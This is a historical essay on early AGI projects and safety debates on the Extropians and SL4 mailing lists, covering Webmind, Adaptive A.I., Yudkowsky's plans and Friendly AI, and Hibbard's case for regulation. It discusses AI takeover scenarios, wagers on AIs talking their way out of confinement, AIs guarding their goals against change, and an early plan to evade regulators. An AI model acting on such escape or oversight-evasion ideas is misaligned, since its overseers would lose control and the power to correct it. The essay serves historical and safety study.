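| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to set up a nonprofit that can accept donations |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with one developer on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
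| About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers, a paid advocate and an office |
| About $100 million to $1 billion or more | The full seed AI project, supporting research and a small nanotechnology laboratory |

He thought the work could begin with $100,000, as long as $300,000 was available to carry it through three years. That would pay two developers $50,000 a year each, leaving nothing for lawyers or equipment. He knew of at least three people who might volunteer part-time if there was no money.

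He expected most of the money to come from foundations and rich individuals, and hoped the Institute would become the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's millionaires. Supporters could also start companies alongside it. His example was "Crimson Headgear", a joke on the name of the Linux company Red Hat. It would sell technical support for the programming language Flare, which would stay free. He noted that the open-source advocate Eric Raymond had just learned that his 0.3 per cent stake in another Linux company, VA Linux, was worth $36 million, but doubted that such valuations would last.

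Profit-seeking companies could also obstruct the plan. Yudkowsky's "nightmare" was that one of them would get a 20-year American patent on an algorithm that every mind needed. He proposed a "patentleft" licence that would require anyone who built on Aicore to let open-source projects use the resulting patents. If that failed in court, programmers overseas could write the disputed parts and users' computers could download them from there. He admitted that this might frighten away some large companies.

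Under the licence, a company could still keep its methods secret, and the open-source project would then have to reinvent them. Companies would have the strongest reason to keep their most valuable discoveries secret, the ones the seed AI would most need. The plan therefore depended on companies finding Aicore profitable enough to improve while still sharing much of what gave them an advantage.

Yudkowsky distrusted the Institute's own board as well. He imagined rich donors joining it because the singularity sounded exciting, then losing their nerve or starting to change the AI's design when it was ready to run. He wanted contracts that let the engineers leave together and take the project elsewhere. Open source made this easier, because the board couldn't withhold the code.

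### The change of plan

The surviving reactions on the Extropians list were friendly at first. John Grigg praised the "tremendous plan" and joked that taking control of the world might upset the powers that be. Yudkowsky replied that he was working on a section about the last minute before the singularity, and that he had already corrected the document to version 1.0.2. In March 2000 Dan Fabulich cited the plan when arguing against a member who wanted to outlaw AI. He wrote that the plan started with a better programming language and a good debugger, and asked whether the law would ban debuggers.

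Yudkowsky abandoned the industry strategy within about a year of publishing it, before it had produced anything usable. In a preface added after the Institute's founding in July 2000, he described much of the document as obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute didn't currently plan to develop the AI as open source, and that three stages of work by a private research team would replace the long series of products. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he now expected.

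Yudkowsky attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might let a team build one with fewer resources, and cited the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The dates are consistent with this explanation, because he had announced that version in May 2000, two months before he and his supporters founded the Institute. He had also expected to revise his ideas. In the original plan, he wrote that the principles he already had were enough, and that in five years everyone would probably laugh at that claim.

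But the new document was only a design, and Yudkowsky had based his case for an industry on the labour of turning a design into a working program. A better theory could reduce that labour by showing that some parts were unnecessary, but no one could know by how much until the program was built. In August 2001, more than a year after the founding, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set two initial goals for the private project. The parts had to work separately, and then together produce one "choreographed" thought, with every step arranged by the programmers in advance. The program hardly existed, so the belief that a small team could manage without an industry was still a forecast.

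The private project also suited Yudkowsky's circumstances better. The industry plan needed someone to write specifications, organise volunteers and answer their questions. In April 2001 Adrian Tymes complained on the list that the plan relied on Flare to solve problems, but outsiders couldn't see how it would. Brian Atkins, a director of the Institute, answered that only documents on the Institute's site were sure to be current. Tymes had earlier offered to help write the language, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait until he shared his notes. Yudkowsky now explained that work couldn't start until the Institute had a full-time person to run it, and that "Friendly AI" had taken up his time. He didn't mention these constraints in the preface, so it isn't clear how much they influenced the earlier decision.

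Samantha Atkins, a programmer on the list, thought that dropping open source "hurts a lot", because people like her would not write significant code for a project unless they knew the code would stay open. The original plan had relied on such volunteers. She also saw little sense in basing a language on XML when Lisp, long popular with AI programmers, was far more flexible. Yudkowsky defended XML that July, saying that he wanted its tree structure, to which programs could add information at any point, and that programmers would normally write in a more readable form.

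The Institute opened one part of the old plan to volunteers. On 24 July 2001, Yudkowsky's *Fwd: flare announcement* (2001) introduced Dmitriy Myshkin as the leader of an open-source project to create the programming language Flare. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) presented it to programmers in general as the next step beyond object orientation, a standard way of organising code. Yudkowsky wrote in August that the AI project still needed Flare as a tool, but that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare". The Institute shelved the language within about a year.

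## The AI companies and the dispute over near-term profit

While Yudkowsky was giving up his plan for an open-source AI industry, two other list members were trying to build general AI inside ordinary companies. Ben Goertzel's Webmind, in New York, had about 130 staff at its peak and closed in April 2001. Peter Voss, who had built and sold a software company in South Africa, started Adaptive A.I. that December. Both men needed investors, who wanted to know what they would get for their money. In December 2004 one of Voss's researchers posted an essay on SL4 that tried to answer them, and Yudkowsky replied that investors were asking the wrong question.

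### Webmind

Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, used "real AI" to mean programs with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy, in contrast to the specialised tools that most of the field worked on. He wanted to build the first such program and sell it. He also hoped it would start a "global brain" by reading everything on the internet, understanding much of it and putting new information back. He thought this could turn the network itself into a new kind of intelligence.

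Goertzel's design treated a mind as a population of small software agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. Some agents found loose associations between ideas, and others used them to guide reasoning. A process modelled on natural selection proposed new concepts, which the reasoning agents evaluated. His team came to think that the finished program would be like a baby and need teachers. Its world would be a simple one of files and directories. If someone told it about moving to a new house, it would understand by comparing this with moving a file from one directory to another.

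In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, written a week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) describes how he paid for this work. Of the six founders, only Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, knew business. Her family put in the first money in early 1998, enough for a few months. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in cash from its readers, which lasted about another six months. A friend's loan and a small Chicago venture capital firm then carried the company into 1999. More than once, the money reached the bank a couple of hours before the pay cheques had to go out. Andy Siciliano, former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, became chief executive in mid-1999, and he and his associates paid the bills for some time after that.

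According to Goertzel, few early investors understood the software. One of the Chicago partners pitched the company to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", telling them they would be rich if it worked and could say they had been in on a really interesting swindle if it failed. During the internet boom, that pitch was enough to raise money for research with no early prospect of profit.

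When Siciliano joined, Goertzel said in a press release from Intelligenesis, as Webmind was then called, that the firm had to concentrate its products on finance while it kept developing the core AI. Its first product, the Market Predictor, combined news stories with price data to forecast financial markets. Goertzel had expected customers to rush to buy it, but there were so many frauds and honest mistakes in market prediction that almost nobody would believe a new system worked. The Market Predictor ended up running one small hedge fund. A program for sorting messages on financial discussion boards attracted interest but no buyers. The Webmind Classification System, which sorted documents by topic or comments on a share into "bullish" and "bearish", found a few customers in 2000, including the American office of a large Swiss bank.

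These products used very little of the AI that the company existed to build, because the AI Engine was too slow and needed too many computers to go inside them. Instead, the team had the engine export rules about how words and concepts were related, which the lighter programs could use to index documents. The company kept spending money on the engine. Programmers in Brazil rewrote its core from scratch in late 1999 and early 2000. At the start of 2001 all its parts ran together for the first time, but the system was hundreds of times too slow to teach. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, which the engineers could tune only by running experiments on the same slow system.

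An overseas media company agreed in the summer of 2000 to invest in Webmind, but withdrew after eight months of negotiation. By then the internet companies that might have bought Webmind's products were laying off staff. A last funding round collapsed when an investor became involved in a minor scandal, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. It had planned to complete the engine in mid-2002, according to its notice that bankruptcy was extremely likely.

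Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and the lack of a product that was easy to sell. He wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start, as companies that design new chips sometimes do. He described the engine as three-quarters finished and compared it to a rocket that lacked only its nosecone. But he also said the team had thought it was almost finished in 1999 and again at the end of 2000, so his estimate of the remaining work is not very reliable. The parts he counted as finished were design and code, and nobody had yet taught the program anything.

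Goertzel kept trying to raise money. The Real AI Institute, which he set up to continue his work, asked for $500,000 in donations by the end of August 2001 and expected to launch a "baby" Webmind by the following March. In June, in *Cognitive Bioscience*, he invited members of SL4 to invest between $1,000 and $1 million in another company. His later firms had more modest products. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* describes Novamente as a software company developing programs that answer questions in ordinary language, and Biomind as a sister firm that licensed data-analysis software to two American public health agencies. By then he was also Director of Research at the Singularity Institute.

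### Slow growth inside a human economy

While Webmind was still paying salaries, Goertzel and Yudkowsky traded comments about Friendly AI on SL4 and found that they had different ideas of how AI would arrive. On 24 October 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that Goertzel seemed to be thinking of an AI that would slowly become more than human and keep operating within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for the rapid case.

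This summary is Yudkowsky's, but it fits Goertzel's business plan. Goertzel wanted to attract customers with Webmind's simple products and then have those customers be the first to test the real AI when it left the laboratory. That plan makes sense only if the AI remains a product for a while after it starts to work. The plan also fits a design in which people have to raise the program from infancy, though the program's rate of progress would depend on human teaching only until it could teach itself.

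Yudkowsky's fallback argument applied even if they disagreed on the odds. A builder who prepares for a sudden takeoff wastes some work if a slow one comes, but a builder who prepares only for a slow takeoff may have no chance to correct his mistake if it is sudden. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Webmind rarely had money for more than a few months ahead, so the wasted work would have been very expensive for it, and any safeguard that delayed its products might have closed the company.

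### Adaptive A.I.

Voss announced his company on 10 December 2001, eight months after Webmind closed. In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, a message to friends, futurists and thinkers, Voss (2001) said the company aimed to build and sell what would probably be the first effective general intelligence engine. He was looking for staff, partners and investors. He said programmers didn't need experience in AI, because nobody had experience of this kind of project.

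*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) described a proposed system with the basic skills needed to learn about any subject. It would acquire its knowledge largely by itself and improve its own cognitive ability through "self-directed learning". This is a milder form of self-improvement than a seed AI rewriting its own code, but the machine was still supposed to become better at learning without its programmers having to improve it.

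The company, which list members called A2I2, grew slowly on little money. A year after the first announcement, Voss (2002) offered one or two full-time jobs in Los Angeles in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, and warned that the pay was mostly "equity and satisfaction". In April 2005, Dienes (2005) advertised on SL4, in *Job*, for a chief technical officer to hire up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists. The company had spent more than three years on a prototype and was starting full-scale development. It planned to build commercial products on the engine, but not to design the engine for any particular product.

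Voss found this hard to keep up. In 2008 he launched a separate company, Smart Action, to commercialise the technology by automating companies' telephone calls. Faggella's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* reports his explanation that typing human knowledge into a system by hand always gives good results sooner and more cheaply than teaching a general learner, so a firm that needs revenue keeps making its AI narrower. Voss eventually used income from the telephone business to pay for research at another company, AGI Innovations. He remained head of Adaptive A.I. until 2017, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*.

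### Corwin's middle band

Justin Corwin was working at A2I2 when he wrote "Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence" for SL4. Yudkowsky (2004) replied on 29 December, quoting the essay at length and answering it passage by passage.

Corwin started from the question people kept asking on behalf of imaginary investors: what is AI good for, and how would his research deliver it? He thought even weak AI would be a whole new industry. But he thought a conservative estimate of its value was nearly impossible, because it would have to assume that AI made money before it changed everything else, that progress was steady enough to price the products, and that the developers kept control of what they had made.

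Corwin saw no reason for AI to stop at human level. A particular design might reach its limit at the level of a mouse or a dolphin, or so far above humans that nobody could measure it. His best guess was that AI would rise through a series of plateaus, each coming faster than the last. The first, which his company was working on, would be at the level of a simple animal and would yield limited products. As the programs became more intelligent, the main difficulty would be training them and transferring what one program had learned to another. He expected this to be the best time for investors.

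During that period, companies would use ordinary programs for routine decisions and people for the most complex ones. AI would handle a new range of decisions in between, those too general or too expensive for an ordinary program but too simple to need a person. As AI became cheaper and more capable, it would take over more decisions from both programs and people.

Price alone could widen it. In an invented example, a company has to choose how to handle one kind of decision for a year. A person costs $4 per decision, while a custom program costs $50,000 to write and almost nothing to run.

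| Decisions in the year | Person | Custom program | AI at $1 each | AI at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 200,000 | $800,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 2,000,000 | $8 million | $50,000 | $2 million | $200,000 |

At $1 per decision, AI is the cheapest choice only for the rarest task. At 10 cents, it is also cheaper than a custom program for the task that comes up 200,000 times, but not for the most common one. Ability sets the other edge of the band, because AI can take over a person's decisions only when it makes them well enough.

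Two of the products already described belong in this band. Webmind's software judged whether messages about a share were hopeful or gloomy, a task that is hard to write rules for and tedious for paid staff. Smart Action later automated telephone calls. Corwin had identified a real market, but a company could still fail in it, as Webmind did, with few sales.

He admitted he had no real evidence of how long the period would last, and he doubted that the firm that started it would get the profits. Governments might refuse to leave such technology in private hands. Several projects might succeed at about the same time. Because AI is software and probably needs no special hardware, rivals could steal it or work out how to copy it. Corwin believed his company would keep its advantage until other projects had comparable theory, technology and talent. That is nearly true by definition, and a profitable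 market would encourage others to catch up. The investors who paid for the first breakthrough might do badly even if the industry made money for decades.

Corwin wrote that he could reassure people by inventing uses for AI that would make "a gazillion dollars", but that this would be dishonest while he had no designs for them. He compared AI with electrical power and computer-aided design, which created their own industries, and conceded that he didn't know how to defend the investment to anyone who mainly wanted money. Yudkowsky agreed with him and regretted that people were penalized for such honesty.

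### How long AI could make money

Yudkowsky thought Corwin's chief mistake was to leave out recursive self-improvement. If AI improved only as fast as people built better computers, there could be "a nice little decade when AI makes money". But an AI might become able to improve itself while still less intelligent than a human and then "FOOM", his word for a sudden takeoff, in which case there would be no such decade. An AI might also take off by absorbing the internet, or by earning a billion dollars and persuading the company's directors to buy it a supercomputer.

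He didn't find the plateaus reassuring either. His own paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* also described plateaus and breakthroughs, but it plotted ability against hardware, knowledge and efficiency, whereas Corwin was talking about time. Suppose a design stays at one level until its software is ten times more efficient. That plateau could last five years if human programmers have to do the work, but only a week if the program can do it itself in that time.

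Corwin's best reply is that a program at the level of a simple animal can't do that work. He expected early designs to be "very lossy and faulty" and badly suited to becoming more intelligent, so people might need a whole new theory to reach the next series of plateaus. Webmind's engine partly supports him, since after years of work its programmers were still trying to make it fast enough to learn. But Corwin had also written that minds need not be equally strong in everything, so a program could be like an animal in most respects and still be excellent at writing code. Yudkowsky had imagined a seed AI in roughly this way in 1998.

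The commercial period begins when an AI can do something people will pay for. In Yudkowsky's argument, it ends when the AI can improve itself without much help. Neither he nor Corwin had a way to estimate how long that period would last. Yudkowsky's argument rules out years of steady profit after self-improvement begins, but it doesn't shorten the period before it. His own industry plan had counted on selling useful products for several years before anyone built a seed AI, and even his billion-dollar scenario requires the company to earn the billion first. The revenue of programming tools such as Claude Code has since shown that AI can make a lot of money before any sudden takeoff, as Corwin expected.

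Yudkowsky later put less weight on extreme speed. In *Reply to Two Visions Of Heritage* (2008), he called everything from a week to a century a narrow window when measured by the number of sequential operations a processor can perform. At two gigahertz, that is about 10¹⁵ operations in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. He wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his argument. Two years is long enough to sell products, though too short for most investors to plan around. A profitable decade could also come before such a takeoff, so the two men could have agreed about near-term profit while disagreeing about the danger.

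### Whether investors distort judgement

Yudkowsky had a second objection, which would apply even if Corwin was right about the decade. He thought people gradually come to care about whatever question others keep asking them. Venture capitalists ask whether AI can make money, not whether somebody will build a Friendly AI before somebody else builds a dangerous self-improving one. Yudkowsky thought the dangerous kind was easier to build. He expected that a researcher who spent his time on the investors' question would develop clever arguments to give them, come to believe those arguments himself and lose track of human survival.

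He gave his own history as an example. For years his parents and others had told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and he got used to arguing against it. He now believed that those arguments had led him to assume wrongly that any superintelligence would be benevolent.

Yudkowsky saw a similar distortion in Corwin's hedging. Corwin had written that AI would "most likely" transform human life, and had then planned for a world in which it didn't. Yudkowsky thought a planner should count this kind of doubt once, when deciding how much a scenario matters, and then plan as if the scenario were true. He illustrated the error with a coin that has a 60 per cent chance of being biased to land heads 90 per cent of the time. If it is biased, the chance of three heads in a row is 73 per cent, so the chance that it is biased and also lands heads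 three times is 44 per cent. Someone who counts the doubt again at every flip gets 16 per cent, and wrongly dismisses the outcome as unlikely. Yudkowsky suspected that people who talk to investors make this mistake constantly, because repeating their doubts makes them sound sane.

Yudkowsky attacked hardest a passage in which Corwin set safety aside. Corwin had written that failure modes and the fastest possible takeoff were worth imagining, but not helpful "in this kind of planning". Yudkowsky answered that he was planning to stop an AI from turning the solar system into paperclips, and knew of nothing that should override that. He also didn't think a builder could choose a plan for other reasons and add safety later. Corwin had described safety concerns as informing his work "secondarily", and Yudkowsky asked what his "PRIMARY concern" was.

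Corwin could reasonably leave a safety plan out of an estimate of sales, as long as the company had one somewhere, because people write separate documents for separate readers. Voss said that his firm had a core group of advisers who tried to think ahead about guiding the technology. But the estimate still had to consider the speed of takeoff, because a forecast of AI's economic effects is wrong if a takeoff cuts it short.

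Corwin had a stronger argument about resources. He didn't believe a few people with no money could solve AI. If he was right, refusing investment would leave the work to other companies, which might care less about safety. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can say how many people a problem needs before knowing how to solve it. He added that being better than the alternatives didn't matter if the plan was inadequate, and that if AI needed many people, Corwin should work out how to do that safely. The first reply also applies to Yudkowsky, who had decided in 2000, before he knew how to build the program, that a small private team might be enough.

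Corwin could also have questioned whether profit was the cause of the problem. In Yudkowsky's story about himself, his parents and other people he argued with distorted his thinking, and none of them was offering him money. The Singularity Institute had to persuade donors, who can steer a researcher's attention as investors do. After Webmind collapsed and Goertzel no longer had investors to please, he was still enthusiastic enough to consider finishing the program in his spare time and releasing it on the internet "like a Napster with a mind", a reference to the music-sharing service.

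Commercial pressure changed what both companies built. It drew Webmind's engineers into market prediction and document sorting, and Voss found that it kept pushing his AI towards narrow tasks. This slowed work on general AI and so made the companies less dangerous from Yudkowsky's point of view. His warning would matter more for a company whose best-selling product was general AI, because its investors would then pay for the work that worried him.

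## Haste, safety and regulation

In 2004 Yudkowsky told Corwin that nothing should override the work of stopping an AI from turning the solar system into paperclips. In 1999 he had seen no need for such work, because he thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself how to behave. The great danger, he believed then, was that superintelligence would come too late. In 2000 he stopped believing that such a mind would naturally be benevolent, but he still wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as he could.

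### The race with nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, and he thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause. He believed that nuclear weapons had built-in limits that had made war between the superpowers unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack those limits. He expected powerful organisations to develop the weapons as fast as they could, try to keep them from everyone else, and use them at once for blackmail or attack. He thought this would probably kill most people, and possibly everyone, though he admitted that he found the individual steps hard to picture.

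He worked out a deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices linking brains to computers | 2020 |
| Useful work from people whose brains surgeons altered in childhood | 2030 |
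| Uploads | 2040 |

At these rates AI would arrive ten years too late. But Yudkowsky thought money and programmers could speed up AI fairly easily, so he aimed for 2005 to 2010. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to accelerate. He argued that even people who would rather trust an upload than an AI shouldn't obstruct AI research, because a fight between the two camps would slow both technologies and make a nanotechnological war more likely.

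Yudkowsky's rule for such choices was to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 per cent and 45 per cent. He didn't assign values, but if a singularity is worth 100, the war −100 and anything else 0, the first action scores 20 and the second 25, so the second is better despite its slightly lower chance of a singularity. Whether the rule favours haste therefore depends on how much delay raises the risk of war and how much it makes the AI safer.

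He also planned for losing the race. He wanted to have designs for survival stations in space and for a "brute-force" seed AI that would use the enormous speed of nanotechnological computers to make up for its stupidity. He cited Deep Blue as a precedent; by his figures, it examined two billion chess moves a second, compared with Kasparov's two. In case of nuclear war, he suggested storing the basic insights of AI research somewhere likely to survive, perhaps in Australia.

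Yudkowsky regarded government as another source of delay. He wanted supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. The project would keep copies of its work in several countries so that it could move to Australia or even China, and programmers might have to go underground and send in their code anonymously. He had dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the internet, mainly because it would have given regulators and protesters an obvious target. He thought the safest path was for politicians not to interfere and for nobody outside a technology-loving minority to hear about the singularity or believe in it. He called the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" "somewhat moot" because he doubted that this path was possible.

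### Leaving the goals to the machine

Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become or create its successors. He and Bostrom had argued the previous December about how those successors would treat humans. Bostrom observed that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He accepted that a superintelligence could work out what was right, but thought it might not want to do it. He therefore wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives and tie them to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

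Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought any set of values programmers wrote down would contain mistakes and contradictions, which might grow as the AI became more intelligent. For example, a rigid definition of "human" might lead an AI to keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to upload their minds or even to relieve their boredom. He gave such constraints a 1 per cent chance of bringing about a paradise. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers instead. If those answers did not favour humans, he thought it would be immoral to have made the AI kind to them.

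Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that safeguards, such as a clause letting humans overrule the AI's other rules by democratic decision, could reduce the risk. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the builders got the values wrong, Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." He said he would still favour human survival even if that was slightly immoral, because people want to survive and the universe has room for them. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed climbing aboard before it picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat.

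In February 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he could build an AI that would operate without initial goals, so the simplest course was to leave them out. He argued that it would still do something worthwhile. If anything has objective value, a superintelligence is the mind most likely to discover it. If nothing does, no outcome is worse than any other, even one in which the AI kills everyone. Someone who doesn't know which is true can therefore ignore the possibility that nothing has value.

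Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that this left out the possibility that a goal can have real value to the person who holds it and none to anyone else. If so, a woman who wants to live loses something real when an AI kills her, but there is no universal moral fact whose discovery would stop the AI. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to dismiss this possibility, under which an AI without human goals is most dangerous. Another member, Billy Brown, doubted that a superintelligence would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why it wouldn't, if the atoms would make it better off.

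Yudkowsky's belief in natural benevolence also supported his case for haste. He told Bostrom that delay always did harm, though how much depended on circumstances. Bostrom thought the builders should take as many precautions as they had time for. A contributor to the December 1998 thread *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?* argued that waiting a year would be right if it greatly improved everyone's chance of survival. For example, if a year's delay added 2 percentage points to the risk that nanotechnology kills everyone, but a year of safety work took 5 points off the risk that the AI does, waiting would be better. Yudkowsky could reject every trade of this kind only because he thought safety work would achieve nothing or would make the AI worse.

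In December 1999 Yudkowsky still described the purpose of AI as "ending human history before it gets ugly". He didn't know what would come next, but he thought it would probably be better than leaving humans in charge until they blew themselves up.

### The change of mind

Yudkowsky's posts to a September 2000 Extropians thread, "Why would AI want to be friendly?", show him changing his position. He relied on a distinction between a *supergoal*, which a mind wants for its own sake, and a *subgoal*, which it wants because it leads to something else. For a person who wants money to buy food, money is a subgoal.

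A member called Zero Powers expected a superintelligence to resent spending its time on humans' "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky answered on 5 September that an evolved human would feel this way, but that nobody could infer a superintelligence's goals from human intuitions. He no longer assumed that it would discover a correct goal. All supergoals now seemed to him arbitrary by default, and in that case he still expected the AI to do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do".

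Michael Lorrey thought that an AI built by humans would also be a product of human evolution, and would understand that it owed its existence to its creators. Yudkowsky replied that evolved beings can build a program without giving it the behaviour that evolution gave them. On 7 September another member, Jon Reeves, asked why an AI would bother to exterminate several billion people. Yudkowsky answered that it would need no motive against them, since it might see no particular difference between humans and other matter and "use us for spare parts". If it had the goal of being friendly, he wrote, that would be because "the programming team put it there".

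Yudkowsky's new position was much closer to what Bostrom had told him in 1998, and few people on the list followed the change. By 24 September Yudkowsky was complaining that he had been talking about it for weeks and nobody was bothering to distinguish subgoals from supergoals.

### Benevolence that survives self-improvement

That September Yudkowsky took a break from *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write what he expected to be a small companion paper on friendliness, but it took him eight months. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced a 740-kilobyte draft, more than twice as long as the rest of the work it belonged to. The finished version followed in June.

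In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits humans and does not harm them, from the point where it can make plans in the real world and however far it develops after that. He ruled out methods that depended on the AI remaining limited or believing something false, because a self-improving AI would outgrow them. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. The AI therefore had to want to be Friendly. In 2002, members of SL4 made wagers on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement.

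In his design, Friendliness is the only supergoal. Everything else, including self-improvement, is a subgoal, valued only as far as the AI expects it to serve Friendliness. This structure also protects Friendliness when the AI rewrites itself, because the AI judges each proposed change by its current goals. A Friendly AI would reject a change that made it indifferent to humans, since it can foresee that humans would suffer. But an AI that started with the wrong goal would protect that goal just as carefully.

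Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat its written goals as an imperfect description of what the programmers meant, and their statements as evidence of what they meant. In an invented example, an AI is 90 per cent sure that it has understood an instruction. Acting brings a benefit of 10 if it has understood correctly, but does damage of 1,000 if it hasn't. Asking first means a loss of 1. If the AI treats its reading as certain, it expects a gain of 10 from acting, so it acts without asking. If it allows for error, it expects a loss of 91 from acting at once, and a gain of 8 from asking first and acting only if it was right.

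He extended the idea from single instructions to the programmers' morality. The AI would study what had led them to their moral judgements, so that it could correct judgements based on factual mistakes and errors in its own code caused by typos. He imagined a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and use that one. At best, he wrote, such an AI would act rightly even if all its programmers had misunderstood what was right.

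This design answers the objection Yudkowsky made to Bostrom in 1998. He still thought programmers would get the values wrong, but he no longer expected an AI to find the right ones unless somebody built it to look in the right place. He also proposed precautions against a sudden takeoff. A "flight recorder" would record the AI's development, and in a "controlled ascent" the AI would hold itself back until the programmers caught up.

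The hardest problem, how the AI would tell the programmers' real intentions from their mistakes, remained unsolved. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised the goal of Friendliness so that the AI would try to do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He still called it an "Artificial Intelligence", though he thought "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. By June 2006, he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory, but he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

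### Hibbard's case for regulation

*Creating Friendly AI* includes a short review of policies, in which Yudkowsky gave regulation a minus sign. Hibbard (2003) quoted Yudkowsky's reasons in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He also thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendly AI well.

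Hibbard replied that corporations and governments, not researchers, would choose the AIs' goals. An individual might make the breakthrough, but the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not $5,000 ones, and the owners of those computers would make the AIs pursue profit, or political and military power. A government might even seize the research, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He thought only a strong public movement, and an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, could make these owners protect everybody's interests.

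Yudkowsky's own history is another reason not to rely on bright researchers. By early 1999 he had probably thought as hard as anyone on the lists about a seed AI's goals, and he had concluded that it didn't need any.

Goertzel suggested that the two sides really disagreed about how fast AI would take off. He thought regulation and peer review might work in a soft takeoff, while much of what the Singularity Institute wrote was more relevant to a hard one. He expected something "semi-hard". On 26 May 2003 Hibbard replied that the first intelligent machines were probably decades away, because no existing program connected a word such as "horse" with the sight, sound and smell of horses. He thought it would then take another few years or decades to reach the singularity.

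He then compared three policies:

1. Governments could prohibit AI. He thought this was technically impossible, because outlaws would build it anyway, and politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits.
2. They could leave it alone, as most members of SL4 wanted. He put the probability of unsafe AI under this policy close to 1. He also thought it politically impossible, since intelligent machines would frighten voters who had grown up with science fiction.
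3. They could allow AI and regulate it, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives.

Hibbard didn't want to regulate the Institute's current work, because he thought rules would be counterproductive until some project achieved a breakthrough. Some people said that officials were too stupid to understand AI. He answered that the government had employed the Manhattan Project's scientists, and that designers would have to prove to regulators that their designs were safe. He didn't expect outlaw projects to overtake law-abiding ones, because the outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a frightened government could fund a safe AI on the scale of its $400 billion defence budget. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and could only hope for more cooperation among democracies.

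His plan requires time between the first convincing signs of machine intelligence and the takeoff. He conceded that if the singularity came too quickly for the public to react, regulation would be too late. But a sudden takeoff also gives a private team less time to notice its mistakes, so it doesn't justify leaving AI unregulated.

Hibbard also accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process, "based on contempt for the general public". It reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, and he warned that such movements lead to human misery when they get power. *The Plan to Singularity* gives the accusation some support, since its safest path was one where most people never learned what was happening. But Yudkowsky's doubt that Congress would write workable rules did not have to come from contempt for voters, and he wanted an AI that would benefit all of them.

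Hibbard is more persuasive when he cites history to warn against trusting individuals' good intentions. If a small team meant well but was wrong, the public would have no way to stop it. His own plan had a similar weakness at a later stage. He expected safe AIs to design more intelligent AIs that human regulators could not understand, and to check one another's work. Voters would then depend on the values the first regulators had approved.

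### Rewarding an AI for human happiness

Hibbard wanted regulators to require that AIs value human happiness. He thought intelligence was essentially reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever brings it a reward. In a 2001 article he had proposed rewarding AIs for human happiness, which they would recognise in people's faces, voices and body language. Programmers could build this with existing or near-future technology, whereas an AI would have to become highly intelligent before it could understand Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness. Hibbard asked what would guide the AI's learning until then, which *Creating Friendly AI* left to the programmers.

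The Extropians had already discussed how an order to make people happy could go wrong. In September 2000 a member called Wilson recalled a science-fiction book in which robots given such an order decide that life itself irritates people, so they kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that this was why a superintelligence needs "a grain of common sense".

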